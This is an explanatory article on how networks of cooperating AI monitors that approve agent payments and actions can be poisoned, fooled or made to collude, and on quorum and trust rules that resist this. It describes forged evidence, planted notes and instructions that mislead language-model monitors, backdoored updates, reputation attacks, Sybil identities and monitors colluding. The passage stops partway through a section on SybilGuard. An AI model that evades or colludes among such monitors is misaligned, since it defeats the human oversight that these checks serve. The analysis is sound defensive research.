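# Poisoning and Collusion in Networks of Cooperating AI Monitors

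## How monitors pool alerts and updates, and how pooling can be corrupted

A monitor is a model, a rule engine or a person that checks an action or event and returns a verdict, such as allow or block. Companies place monitors in front of AI agents that pay invoices, send messages or change code, much as they have long used intrusion detection systems on their computer networks. A monitor that works alone has to discover every threat itself, but when several monitors join a network and share what they find, one discovery can protect every participant, or node. Errors spread the same way, and an adversary can introduce them on purpose. Poisoning means putting false alerts, false evidence or harmful updates into what the network shares.

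### One false alert and one harmful update

Suppose ten companies each have one monitor that checks the payments their AI agents propose. The monitors share a list of bank accounts that fraudsters use. Each entry is an alert, a shared claim that a particular thing is harmful. Nine monitors work properly, and an attacker controls the tenth.

The attacker wants to hurt a parts supplier that all ten companies use. Monitor 10 publishes an alert saying that the supplier's account belongs to a fraudster. The list software confirms from the signature that the alert came from monitor 10 and adds the entry. The other nine monitors load it at their next refresh. When the agents next propose to pay the supplier, all ten monitors block the payments, although every payment is correct. Nine of the ten monitors raise these false alarms because they handle list entries as their owners configured them to.

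An update is a shared change to how nodes detect threats: a rule, a signature, a memory entry or new model weights. Suppose monitor 10 now shares a memory entry, a stored note that the monitors consult when they judge a payment. According to the note, the bank has already verified any account change submitted on a certain form. The nine others adopt it, and for three weeks nothing happens. Then forged invoices arrive at all ten companies with that form attached, and the monitors clear them, so each invoice is a missed threat. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), a review of 116 papers, describes the same delay in single agents, where a malicious document can corrupt an agent's memory and change its behaviour weeks later, with no visible anomaly at either time. If the update is new model weights, the hidden behaviour is a backdoor, which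 appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

The false alert affected one account, and the supplier would expose it by phoning to complain. The harmful update changed how the monitors judged a whole class of future payments, and nobody had a reason to complain until the money had gone. Deleting the alert ends the blocking, but after deleting the memory entry, the companies still have to work out which of three weeks' verdicts depended on it.

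Nodes also share verdicts, which are their answers on a case that is still open. A false verdict from monitor 10 affects only that case, and only if the network's rule for combining verdicts lets it.

### Three layouts

The common list in the example is a central hub. The nearest real system is MISP, an open-source platform that organisations use to exchange threat intelligence. A member writes up an incident as an "event", attaches data points such as addresses, domains or file fingerprints, flags those fit for automatic detection, and publishes the event. Subscribers copy it, and their security tools compare network traffic and files with the flagged entries. CIRCL's *MISP Foundations for Integration* (2026), workshop material from the Luxembourg incident-response centre, demonstrates this with a tool that has no signature of its own for an attack and raises an alarm based only on what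 another member published. The material recommends refreshing the local list every 15 to 30 minutes, and its stated goal is for published entries to reach sensors "with zero human steps".

Monitor 10's false alert takes this path, and CIRCL has several safeguards along it. Warning lists catch well-known harmless addresses before they reach detection, a reviewer checks entries before setting the detection flag, and old entries expire. An obscure supplier's account would not be on a warning list, so in the example only the reviewer could keep it out of detection.

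MISP installations can connect directly to each other as well as through a hub. Each event has a distribution level. CIRCL's *Synchronization and Sharing* explains that an event marked for "connected communities" drops one level when one installation pushes it to another and can go no further by that route, while an event marked for "all communities" keeps its level at every step. Members can record that an entry was a false positive. But changing a filter does not recall copies already sent, so a correction has to travel every route that the false alert took.

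A hub has an obvious weakness, which Kolokotronis, Brotsis and colleagues (2021), in *On Blockchain Architectures for Trust-based Collaborative Intrusion Detection*, call a single point of failure: if the central unit stops, so does the protection. In a peer-to-peer network there is no such unit. The classic design comes from Fung, Zhang and colleagues (2011), in *Dirichlet-Based Trust Management for Effective Collaborative Intrusion Detection Networks*. Each node keeps a list of acquaintances. When it sees something suspicious that it cannot classify, it sends them a query, and each replies with a risk ranking *a* between 0 and 1. The node then computes a weighted average,

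combined ranking = Σ(*T* × *a*) / Σ*T*,

where *T* is its trust in each acquaintance, and it leaves out anyone whose trust falls below a threshold. This is trust weighting. The trust values come largely from test messages, bogus queries to which the sender already knows the answer and which look like real ones.

Slips, an open-source intrusion prevention system, works in a similar way. According to the documentation page Slips' *P2P*, a node that blocks an address sends its peers a "blame report" telling them to block it too. The receivers weigh the report by their trust in the sender and treat it as one piece of evidence. When a node encounters a new address, it also queries its peers and waits three seconds for their replies. The module handles only internet addresses and is off by default.

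In the scheme of Kolokotronis and colleagues, each node scores an outside address from 0 (malicious) to 1 (harmless), averages its peers' scores weighted by credibility, and blocks the address if the result is at or below a cut-off. Suppose the ten monitors use this scheme with equal weights and a cut-off of 0.45. If nine of them know the supplier well and score it 0.9, a score of 0 from monitor 10 lowers the average only to 0.81, and the payments go through. If the supplier is new, the nine have no evidence and give it the neutral score of 0.5. The same false score from monitor 10 then lowers the average to 0.45, and the monitors block the payments. Pooling is most useful for threats that only one node has seen, but in those cases the other nodes also have the least evidence to counter a false report.

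The third layout is a quorum, a set of nodes whose agreement is enough for the network to act. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, built one for payments. An AI agent proposes a payment to a gateway, which holds it and sends the same copy to twelve monitors. Each monitor pairs one of four small language models with one of three sources: the invoice e-mail, the company's own vendor record or the supplier's web portal. Every monitor also sees the user's request and the agent's written justification. It returns a signed "ok" or "bad", and the gateway pays once the approvals satisfy its rule. No monitor adopts another's alert, so a corrupted monitor gains only one vote on one payment. Several monitors can still go wrong together because they read the same document.

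### Fooled, compromised and colluding monitors

When monitor 10 sends its false alert, the other nine monitors receive only the message. The false alert could have had any of three causes, and each needs a different remedy.

A fooled monitor works as designed but gives a wrong verdict, because someone manipulated its input or because it simply erred. A compromised monitor no longer performs its role. An adversary may control it, but Fung and colleagues also list software bugs, a faulty new configuration and a malicious owner as causes. The owner of a compromised monitor can revoke its key and rebuild it. A fooled monitor doesn't need rebuilding, and the fix is to deal with the forged invoice or planted note that misled it. Zanolini also points out that which monitors are fooled depends on the case before them, so an attacker who chooses the case also chooses, within limits, which monitors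 fail. A monitor can therefore have a spotless record and pass every test message but still be fooled by a forged invoice.

Collusion means that two or more nodes break the rule they were given by supporting each other's verdicts, whether by agreement or learned habit. From outside, it can look just like several monitors being fooled at once. Zanolini gives the example of three strong models that all read the same forged e-mail and approve the fraud, and calls them "one monitor counted three times". This is not collusion but a correlated failure, in which several nodes are wrong on the same case because they share a cause. The distinction hardly matters for choosing a voting rule, and Zanolini treats colluding monitors as one more set that fails together, but it matters a good deal for prevention. Giving the three models different documents would prevent their shared mistake but would do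 little against monitors that had settled on approving whatever the others approve.

### Why false alarms and missed threats need separate treatment

A single accuracy figure can hide a useless monitor, because one that blocks everything never misses a threat and one that clears everything never raises a false alarm. Zanolini therefore says an approval rule should be both safe (it executes no bad action) and live (it blocks no good one). If a test includes only attempts to push fraud through, the strictest rule will score best, because the test doesn't measure how easily an attacker could stop honest payments.

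The two errors can also arise in different ways and affect different monitors. In the payment panel, a forged invoice could mislead only the monitors that read it. The agent's justification went to all twelve monitors, so a fake security notice in it could lead susceptible models to refuse a correct payment, whatever source they read.

What one corrupted node can do depends on whether the network allows or blocks activity by default. A network that shares alerts allows activity until a node objects, so one false alert may be enough to cause a block, but an attacker who wants to hide a real threat must silence or outweigh every node that has noticed it. An approval panel blocks a payment until enough monitors approve it, so a silent monitor counts against the payment, and a fraudulent payment gets through only if several monitors wrongly approve it.

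Trust scores can favour one kind of error without anyone quite intending it. Fung and colleagues penalise a node more for understating a risk than for overstating it, which makes sense if missed intrusions are the main worry. As a result, dishonest nodes that exaggerated risks kept more trust in their simulation than those that understated them. This is the wrong preference for a payment network whose attacker wants to stop honest payments, because that attacker would exaggerate risks.

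### Attacks on reputation

Once a network weights nodes by their record, attackers have a reason to target that record. The attack names below come mostly from Fung and colleagues and from *A Blockchain-Based Trust Management Framework with Verifiable Interactions* (Pal, Hill and colleagues, 2021).

- Bad-mouthing: a node deliberately under-rates an honest participant, so that others discount it.
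- Good-mouthing: a node deliberately over-rates an accomplice, which gains influence it has not earned.
- Betrayal: a node behaves well until its peers trust it and then starts sending false reports.
- Alternation, or the on-off attack: a node mixes good and bad behaviour so that its score never drops far enough for exclusion.
- Re-entry under a new identity, also known as whitewashing or the newcomer attack: a node with a bad record leaves and registers again, which wipes the record clean.
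- Sybil attack: one party poses as many nodes to gain votes or reputation. *On the Trust and Trust Modelling for the Future Fully-Connected Digital World* (2021) separates this from re-entry, where the point of the new identity is to escape an old history.
- Collusion: several nodes, which may all be real, back each other's false reports.

Attackers combine these methods. Pal and colleagues note that a lone bad-mouther barely moves a score that many nodes contribute to, so attackers add Sybil identities or colluding partners. To limit re-entry, Fung and colleagues place every newcomer on probation and ignore its answers during that period, but this also wastes whatever an honest newcomer knows. Their trust values give recent behaviour more weight, so a traitor's standing falls quickly. Alternation is harder to counter, and Pal and colleagues concede that their own system would struggle to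 detect it. A score based on past conduct also offers little protection against a node that sends hundreds of accurate alerts and one false one, if the false one is all the attacker needs.

### Why evidence from security networks has to stand in

Large shared networks of AI monitors have little published operating history. InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that cut detection and response times by 40% in a telecom operator's 5G core, but that is one company's system. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance was only announcing plans for an exchange of findings, according to *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026). Relevant research is also sparse. Chu sorted the surveyed papers by which part of an agent system they concern and how slowly the attack unfolds. Slow attacks on coordination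 between agents, on the surrounding ecosystem and on governance received 9 of 144 classifications. Chu did the sorting alone, so the exact count is uncertain, but the shortage of research on these attacks is large.

Much of the evidence comes from shared threat intelligence and collaborative intrusion detection, which have a longer record than networks of AI monitors. Results about how a message spreads, or what happens when a hub fails, depend mainly on the network's layout and should carry over to AI monitors where the layout is the same. Results about trust scores depend on how individual nodes go wrong, which differs for language-model monitors in three main ways.

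A language model may follow an instruction planted in the material it is checking. A rule engine that compares account numbers will still be fooled by a forged record, but nothing else in the invoice changes its result. Shared alerts could also carry planted instructions. CIRCL presents a connector that lets AI assistants search and read MISP events, which can include free-text reports. A poisoned report might change how the assistant judges everything else it reads, as well as making a false claim about an address.

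Language-model monitors also vary from run to run. Zanolini ran the small models at the usual sampling setting, which draws each word at random from a probability distribution, so an attack that fooled a monitor on one payment could fail on the next. The pilot study therefore repeated each attack on 20 payments and counted a monitor as reliably fooled only if it failed on at least half. Fung and colleagues' simulated intrusion detectors also give random answers, so the difference is one of degree, but it makes a single failed test message weak evidence about whether a language-model monitor is corrupt.

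Finally, monitors often share a base model. If ten companies rent the same model, their ten nodes have, for many purposes, the same weaknesses. Buying from different suppliers may help less than expected. In Zanolini's payment panel, reading the same source predicted which monitors failed together far better than sharing a model family did. That result comes from four small model families on one synthetic task, so it does not show that a common model is harmless. It is still a reason to check where agreeing monitors got their information before counting their alerts as independent evidence.

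## How many corrupted monitors a vote can survive

Suppose two monitors check a payment and at most one of them is faulty, whether fooled or compromised. Monitor 1 approves the payment and monitor 2 refuses it. Either the payment is legitimate and monitor 2 is at fault, or it is a fraud and monitor 1 is at fault. The gateway that releases the money has only the two signed verdicts, which are the same in both cases, so any rule it follows will give the same decision in both and be wrong in one.

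With a third monitor, the gateway can require two approvals. One faulty monitor then cannot get a fraud through alone, and the two sound monitors are enough to approve a correct payment. More generally, if *f* of *n* monitors are faulty, they can give a fraud *f* approvals, so the threshold must be at least *f* + 1. They can also withhold *f* approvals from a correct payment, so the threshold can be at most *n* − *f*. A threshold can meet both conditions only if *n* is at least 2*f* + 1. With exactly 2*f* + 1 monitors, the only threshold that works is a simple majority, *f* + 1.

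This bound holds for factual checks, where a right answer exists and every sound monitor eventually returns it. It also assumes that all the monitors see the same payment.

### When nodes can tell different peers different things

A node with a Byzantine fault may behave in any way, including telling different nodes different things. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which a commander sends an order to his lieutenants by messenger, and some of these officers may be traitors. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

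A commander and two lieutenants cannot reliably agree on an order if one of the three is a traitor. Suppose lieutenant 1 receives the order to attack, and lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander ordered a retreat. If lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and lieutenant 1 must attack. But the commander may instead be a traitor who sent each lieutenant a different order. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he attacks in both. By the same reasoning, lieutenant 2 obeys the traitor's order to retreat, and the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

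A fourth officer solves the problem. Each lieutenant passes on the order he received, then follows the majority of the three values he holds. If one lieutenant lies, the other two each hold two true copies of the order and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they hold the same three values and make the same choice. For *m* traitors, Lamport and colleagues show that 3*m* + 1 officers are necessary and sufficient. If a method worked with fewer, three officers could each play the parts of a third of the army and solve the unsolvable three-officer problem. The bound is the same even if the lieutenants only need to attack within ten minutes of each other, so it probably also applies to monitors that exchange risk scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts.

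Unforgeable signatures make the problem solvable for any number of traitors, because a commander who signs two different orders is exposed when the lieutenants compare them. But the 1982 model assumes that officers can detect a missing message. On a network with no known limit on delays, a silent node may be faulty or just slow, and the higher bound applies again even with signatures.

*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the counting argument. Suppose a network has *N* nodes, of which up to *f* are corrupted, and acts once *q* nodes have signed. The corrupted nodes may never sign, so *q* can be at most *N* − *f*. Any two groups of *q* signers share at least 2*q* − *N* members. If this overlap is larger than *f*, it includes a node that follows the rules and never signs two conflicting decisions, so two such decisions cannot both pass. Together, the two requirements give *N*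 > 3*f*. The smallest such network has 3*f* + 1 nodes and a quorum of 2*f* + 1.

Which bound applies depends on the job. Zanolini sorts checks into three kinds:

| Kind of check | Example | Nodes needed for *f* faults |
|---|---|---|
| Self-verifying | A monitor produces a signed order that names a different payee | *f* + 1 |
| Factual | Payee and amount match the order | 2*f* + 1 |
| Judgement, or an agent that shows monitors different versions | "Is this e-mail appropriate?" | 3*f* + 1 |

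Zanolini's payment panel needs only 2*f* + 1 monitors to tolerate *f* corrupted ones, because its gateway sends every monitor the same data. In a peer-to-peer network such as Slips, a node could send a blame report to some peers and withhold it from others. But the higher bound matters only if the nodes must reach a common decision, and each Slips node decides for itself what to block. Ten companies would need to meet the higher bound if they had to keep identical copies of one blocklist without a central hub.

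### Honest monitors that agree on a wrong answer

Both bounds depend on a value of *f* that the operator has to choose. The 3*f* + 1 rule holds however closely the traitors coordinate, provided there are no more than *f* of them, but weaknesses shared between monitors can make the operator's estimate of *f* too low. An operator who expects one monitor in ten to fail at a time will set *f* to 1, but if seven of the ten run the same model, one flaw in that model can make all seven fail together. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) objects that the rule assumes nodes fail independently, which is unsafe for language models from the same family, but this objection applies to the choice of *f* rather than to the rule itself.

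In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, He and Yu show that a vote can fail without any attacker inside the network. Fooled monitors sign correctly, answer on time and never contradict themselves, yet enough of them may approve a bad action for it to pass. The paper proves that no rule based only on signatures and votes can prevent this, because any set of votes the rule accepts could also have come from monitors that all misjudged a bad action. A guarantee therefore needs something more, such as a trusted verifier or a limit on how many monitors can make the same mistake. Adding copies of the same model doesn't provide that limit. If a panel has enough copies to meet the threshold, and a hidden flaw makes them all approve a bad action with probability *p*, the panel will approve it with probability at least *p*, however many more copies join.

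He and Yu then put such a limit into the thresholds. They keep *f* for compromised monitors and add two allowances. The first, *e*, is the largest number of rule-following monitors that will wrongly approve the same bad action. The second, *u*, is the largest number that will fail to give a good action a usable approval. The threshold *q* must satisfy three conditions:

- *q* > *f* + *e*, so that a bad action cannot collect enough approvals;
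- 2*q* − *N* > *f*, so that two conflicting decisions cannot both pass;
- *q* ≤ *N* − *f* − *u*, so that a good action can still pass.

With both allowances at zero, these conditions give the classical minimum of 3*f* + 1 monitors. If one monitor may be compromised, three more may wrongly approve and two may wrongly withhold approval, the smallest workable panel has eight monitors instead of four, and its only workable threshold is five approvals.

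An operator has to estimate both allowances from labelled test cases. He and Yu warn that an average over ordinary work can mislead, because attackers pick their cases. Measuring how often pairs of monitors fail together also isn't enough to determine how often larger groups do. If three monitors each err on half of all cases, with no correlation between any two, all three may be wrong together on a quarter of the cases or on none.

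Measurements of ordinary errors, with nobody attacking, already show how poor an assumption independence is. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics turns this into an effective number of independent votes,

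effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation),

which for *k* = 9 gives about 2.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When they were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time. Established ways of combining the votes, including weighting judges by accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges, even with the correct answers available for setting the weights.

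People also disagree on many of these questions, but on the main dataset their disagreement explained at most 14% of the gap. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the task was not monitoring, so the figure of 2.2 may not hold for a current panel of payment monitors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar loss for ten open-weight judges, whose unanimous verdict carried about 3.5 judges' worth of evidence. Changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not remove the shared errors.

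### Listing the sets that can fail together

If nodes tend to fail in groups, a rule can be designed around those groups. For this purpose, Malkhi and Reiter introduced the fail-prone system in *Byzantine Quorum Systems* (1997). It is a list of sets of nodes, none contained in another, and it assumes that all the faulty nodes on any occasion lie inside one of the listed sets. Malkhi and Reiter were thinking of servers that an attacker might capture together because they share a building, administrators, or hardware and software. The old assumption that any *f* nodes may fail is the special case in which the list contains every set of *f* nodes.

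Two more definitions replace the counting. The cover number is the smallest number of listed sets that together include every node. A kernel is a set of nodes that fits inside no listed set, so at least one of its members must be sound. The kernel rule approves an action once the approvers form a kernel.

Suppose six monitors rent their models from three providers, two per provider, and only one provider can fail at a time. The list then contains three pairs, one for each provider, and the cover number is 3. Any two monitors with different providers form a kernel, so two approvals are enough if they come from different providers. A rule that only counts approvals has to allow for any two monitors failing, so it needs three.

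For a factual check, the kernel rule never passes a bad action, because every kernel contains a sound monitor and sound monitors approve only good actions. It also passes every good action if the sound monitors always form a kernel. They fail to form one only if they all fit inside another listed set, which means that two listed sets together include every monitor. No rule works in that case, by the argument about two monitors at the start of the section, with a set in place of each monitor. A rule that is both safe and live therefore exists exactly when the cover number is greater than 2. If any *f* of the *n* monitors may fail, this is the familiar condition *n* > 2*f*.

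Other tasks need higher cover numbers. For quorums whose nodes must agree despite Byzantine faults, no three listed sets may cover the network. *Symmetry all the way down* (2026) restates this condition, which matches *n* > 3*f*. Malkhi and Reiter's main application was storage whose readers cannot verify the data themselves, which requires that no four sets cover the network. *Asymmetric Distributed Trust* (2019) lets each participant keep its own list, which would suit companies that trust different suppliers, and gives a corresponding condition under which the participants' quorums can still work together.

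### Nine monitors in a grid

Zanolini uses a grid to show what the list adds. Three model families each read three sources, which makes nine monitors. The attacker has a text that fools every model of one family and has also forged one source, which fools everything that reads it. If the attacker chooses family A and the invoice, the result is:

| | Invoice | Vendor record | Supplier's portal |
|---|---|---|---|
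| Family A | fooled | fooled | fooled |
| Family B | fooled | sound | sound |
| Family C | fooled | sound | sound |

Five of the nine monitors approve the fraudulent payment, so it passes a majority vote. Raising the threshold to six approvals stops it. But the attacker can also make those five monitors refuse a correct payment, which leaves only four approvals. No threshold prevents both attacks, because stopping the fraud requires a threshold of at least six and letting the correct payment through requires one of at most four.

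Weighting the monitors' votes does not help, whatever the weights. The attacker can choose among nine combinations of a family and a source, and each monitor falls within five of them. If the weights add up to 1, the total weight of the fooled monitors averages 5/9 across the nine attacks, so at least one attack fools monitors with 5/9 of the weight or more. To stop that attack from passing a fraud, the threshold must be above 5/9. To let a correct payment through when the same attack tries to block it, the threshold must be at most 4/9, because the remaining monitors have no more weight than that. No threshold meets both requirements. The same is true when the weights are trust scores set before the votes come in, even if the scores describe each monitor's past accuracy perfectly.

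The kernel rule instead checks whether one family and one source could account for all the approvals. In the table above they could, since every approval comes from family A or from the invoice, so the gateway refuses the fraudulent payment. If the same attack targets a correct payment, the four remaining approvals come from families B and C reading the vendor record and the portal. Removing any one family and any one source still leaves an approval, so at least one approver must be sound, and the gateway pays. These four approvals are better evidence than the five for the fraudulent payment. Even three would be enough if they came from three different families reading three different sources.

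On this grid, a rule that counts causes instead of monitors can refuse a correct payment. The attacker can corrupt two causes, so the rule would require approvals that trace back to at least three. But two corrupted families could also account for the four honest approvals. The kernel rule avoids this problem because its list specifies one family and one source, not any two causes.

The difficulty for weighted votes depends on the size of the grid. With four families and four sources, the same kind of attack fools only seven of the sixteen monitors, and an ordinary vote with a threshold of eight or nine is safe and live. The grid is also only a model, and Zanolini's real monitors failed together by source far more than by family.

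### Fooled into approving, fooled into blocking

A single list of the sets of monitors that could be faulty assumes that every faulty monitor can both approve bad actions and block good ones. That is right for compromised monitors, but a fooled monitor makes only one of these errors at a time, and the two errors can affect different monitors. Zanolini therefore keeps two lists, one of sets that an attack can fool into approving a bad action and one of sets that it can fool into blocking a good one. A safe and live rule exists if and only if the lists meet the cross-cover condition, which is that no set from the first list combined with a set from the second includes every monitor.

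Suppose there are four monitors, and an attacker can make any one of them approve a fraud or any two of them refuse a correct payment. Requiring two approvals works, because a fraud gets only one and a correct payment still gets two. The older theory puts every group the attacker can corrupt on a single list, without separating the two kinds of failure. That list would include every pair, and since two pairs can cover all four monitors, the theory would wrongly imply that no rule works.

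The condition fails when one language model checks the invoice, another checks the supplier's portal, and a rule engine checks the vendor record. A planted note can make both models reject a correct payment, leaving only the rule engine to approve it. If the attacker instead forges the vendor record, only the rule engine approves a fraudulent payment. The gateway receives the same verdicts in both cases, so any rule will either allow the fraudulent payment or block the correct one, even if the two attacks never happen together. If a second rule engine replaces the model on the portal, the note can affect only the remaining model. The correct payment then still gets two approvals, and requiring two is again safe and live.

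Suppose that *b* of the *n* monitors are compromised, another *a* can be fooled into approving, and another *r* can be fooled into blocking. Zanolini's condition is then *n* ≥ *a* + *r* + 2*b* + 1. The first and third conditions in He and Yu give the same inequality in different notation. Their second condition, on the overlap of quorums, does not apply because the payment panel has a single gateway, so no agreement between gateways is needed.

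The two lists also make it easier to build a rule. The most permissive safe rule is the kernel rule for the first list alone, so its safety does not depend on knowing who can be persuaded to refuse. The second list is needed only to check that honest payments still get through. If the first list contains only the readers of each source, the rule is to pay once the approvers have read at least two sources. With four families on three sources, suppose the attacker can forge one source or persuade any three families to refuse. After persuasion, the remaining approvals all come from one family, but that family has read three sources, so the gateway pays. A weighted vote also fails here, because its threshold would have to be above 1/3, since some source's readers carry at least that much weight, and no higher than 1/4, since some family carries no more than that.

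Refusals are weaker evidence than approvals in such a network. If one note can persuade three of four families to refuse, nine refusals out of twelve do not show that a payment is bad.

### The structural epistemic cut

He and Yu's *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) approaches the same problem from the causes. It starts with a list of root faults, such as a stale data feed, a corrupted document or a broken tool, and a record of which reviewers each fault reaches. Every reviewer also has its own private fault. The structural epistemic cut is the smallest number of root faults that together reach enough reviewers to authorise an action.

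In their example, three of five reviewers must approve an action, and three of the five receive the same stale telemetry feed. The cut is 1 because that feed alone can lead to enough approvals. If it wrongly shows that nobody is using a database, those three may all approve deleting it, and the two better-informed reviewers cannot stop them. A group of three reviewers with separate sources who must all agree has a cut of 3, even though it is smaller.

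An obvious response is to add reviewers. If the threshold stays the same, this cannot raise the cut, and the proof is short:

1. Let the threshold be *m* approvals, and take the smallest group of root faults that reaches some *m* of the present reviewers.
2. Add any number of new reviewers without changing which old reviewers each fault reaches.
3. The same *m* reviewers can still authorise the action, because the threshold has not moved, and the same faults still reach all of them.
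4. The cut of the larger panel is therefore no higher than before. It may be lower, since the newcomers create new combinations of *m* reviewers that fewer faults might reach.

In the example, a panel of a hundred reviewers that still needed only three approvals would have a cut of 1. But if four reviewers with separate sources join and the threshold rises to five of nine, the stale feed supplies three approvals and two more faults must supply the rest, so the cut rises to 3. The cut measures only safety, so an operator who raises the threshold still has to check that honest actions can pass.

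The cut also depends on how far back the list of causes goes. Two reviewers who query different services, and who must both approve, appear to have a cut of 2, but the cut is 1 if both services read the same database. He and Yu prove that finding a shared cause can lower the cut but never raise it, so any error from an incomplete list makes the vote look safer than it is.

### What the theorems need to know

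The proofs apply unchanged to AI monitors because they hold for any kind of monitor, but their premises are harder to meet. Every rule based on groups needs a complete list of the ways monitors can fail together. For the cut to be a true minimum on the number of faults behind an unsafe approval, He and Yu assume that each mistaken approval traces back to at least one listed cause and that the record lists every reviewer each cause can reach. Nobody can fully confirm these assumptions for language models whose training data overlap in unknown ways. He and Yu advise treating unknown dependencies as shared, which is prudent but will make many panels look too weak to approve anything. All the counts also assume that each node is a separate party, which a Sybil attack would make false.

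He and Yu tested the cut by derivation and simulation. Their simulated reviewers fail at random with set probabilities once a shared fault reaches them. When two of three reviewers had to approve, a faulty shared source led to unsafe approvals in 97.3% of runs, and in 96.8% when the reviewers had three different model labels. With separate sources, the figure was 6.7%. These results confirm that the software matches the formulas, but they are not evidence that real models from different families fail alike, because the simulation assumed it. He and Yu also specify 120 tasks for testing real models, but leave those tests for later work.

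Even a complete list may reveal too few independent sources. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, count the parties an attacker would have to corrupt to remove all the evidence for a fact. A national sanctions list that copies a United Nations entry adds nothing to this count, since corrupting the UN entry removes both. A network needs more than 2*k* independent sources to recover the correct value when *k* of them may be corrupted, which is again the classical bound. If the network can hand disagreements to a person instead, two independent sources are enough to catch one corruption.

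Pandey and colleagues then looked for such sources in 70,966 sanctions entries. By a generous estimate, about 15% had three or more independent issuers, and roughly three-quarters had only one. None of 450 software packages had three independent sources for its origin, because the seemingly separate build record and link back to the code repository both came from GitHub. When a fact has only one source and that source may be corrupted, no voting rule can make it safe to act on. Pandey and colleagues therefore require a supplier's bank account to match both the bank's own name records and a list of accounts approved when the supplier was first registered. Their guarantee assumes that the attacker can corrupt neither.

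## Why fake identities defeat voting, and what limits them

A network of ten monitors can tolerate three Byzantine faults if it requires seven signatures to act. Suppose the owner of monitor 10 registers twenty more monitors, each with its own name and key. One party now runs 21 of the network's thirty nodes. If the quorum is still seven, that party can fill it three times over. If the quorum grows with the membership, thirty nodes can tolerate nine faults and need 21 signatures, all of which this party can supply. It can then pass any decision alone, or block one by withholding its signatures.

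Averaging also fails, and with fewer fake identities. In the scoring scheme of Kolokotronis and colleagues, a single false score of 0 from monitor 10 could not block a supplier that nine other monitors scored at 0.9. If monitor 10's owner registers eight more monitors and all nine report 0, the average falls to 8.1/18, or 0.45, which is the cut-off, and the monitors block the supplier.

This is a Sybil attack, and it happens in practice. *SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues) mentions attacks observed in Maze, a peer-to-peer system, and researchers who found the widely used eMule system surprisingly easy to attack.

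### Douceur's argument

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) named the attack and showed why it is hard to prevent. A node can observe unfamiliar identities only through their messages. To check whether two of them belong to different parties, it can rely on a trusted agency, its own tests or reports from other nodes. The paper examines what the last two methods can achieve without a trusted agency.

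A test can separate two identities only if it sets a task that one party could not do for both. For example, the node can send each identity a random number and ask for values that, combined with it and put through a hash function, give a result ending in *n* zeros. Finding such values takes a number of attempts proportional to 2ⁿ⁻¹, while checking them takes one. Two problems remain:

- The test cannot be harder than the weakest honest node can manage. A party with *ρ* times that node's resources can therefore pass as *ρ* identities.
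- If the node tests identities at different times, one computer can pass for any number of them, one after another. Storage tests are a partial exception, because the node can keep asking for pieces of the stored data, but then the test permanently occupies most of each participant's disk.

Vouching has similar problems. Suppose a node accepts any identity that *q* accepted identities vouch for. An attacker who already has *q* accepted identities can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes. Even an attacker with one ordinary computer can gain extra identities if the honest nodes run their tests at different times. The attacker divides the honest nodes into groups of *q* and presents a different identity to each group in turn, so that every identity has *q* honest vouchers. With thirty honest nodes and *q* = 3, the attacker gets ten identities.

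To prevent these attacks, participants would need nearly equal resources, they would all have to test one another at the same time, and *q* would have to exceed the number of faulty nodes in the whole system. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for a large network. His model also favors the defenders, because in it every message arrives and nobody can flood the network.

Equal resources are even less plausible for AI monitors, because one honest member may run a small rule engine and another a large model in a data centre. But the proof assumes that members are strangers, and a group of ten companies that admits members by contract already has an identification authority, even if it is only an administrator with a list.

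### Certificates and prices

How well certificates limit fake identities depends on how the issuer checks applicants. If the issuer accepts any registered company, the owner of monitor 10 can register twenty companies and get a certificate for each. Some systems also depend on an authority without quite intending to. Douceur gives the example of CFS, a storage system that derived each node's identity partly from its internet address. CFS therefore depended on the central allocation of addresses, which a proposed privacy extension to the internet protocol would have weakened. Yu and colleagues add that attackers can steal addresses, and can get past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to require a human, by reposting them on a website whose visitors solve them. CAPTCHAs are also poorly suited to a network whose honest members are machines.

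The alternative is to require each identity to supply computing work, a deposit, or a stake that gives it voting power. If an identity costs €1,000, twenty cost €20,000, which is worth spending for an attacker with a forged invoice for €200,000. A higher price deters more attackers but also keeps out small honest members. A refundable deposit deters attackers only if they risk losing it, which requires someone to later prove the verdict false. Weighting votes by stake, as some trust chains for intrusion detection do, removes the gain from splitting one node into 21, because the total stake stays the same. But it also gives the most influence to whoever can afford the largest stake.

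Requiring a good record also makes fake identities harder to use, but *SybilGuard* (Yu et al., 2008) points out that a later betrayal often does much more damage than the earlier good behaviour was worth. In an alert network, good behaviour may take almost no effort, because a fake monitor can repeat alerts that others have already confirmed.

### Limits from the graph of relationships

SybilGuard relies on a task that is harder to automate, winning the trust of real people. Its graph has a node for each identity and a link for each pair who trust each other in the real world. An attacker can create a million fakes and link them to each other freely, but a link to an honest node, called an attack edge, requires an honest person to trust the attacker. A large group of fakes therefore connects to the honest part of the graph through only a few links, and such bottlenecks should be rare among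 honest users.

The protocol uses random routes to detect the bottleneck. Each node keeps a fixed random table that pairs every incoming link with one outgoing link, and each identity sends a route of length *l* through the graph. Two routes that arrive over the same link leave over the same link, so they merge and never separate. A node accepts a newcomer if their routes cross and the newcomer has registered its key at the crossing point.

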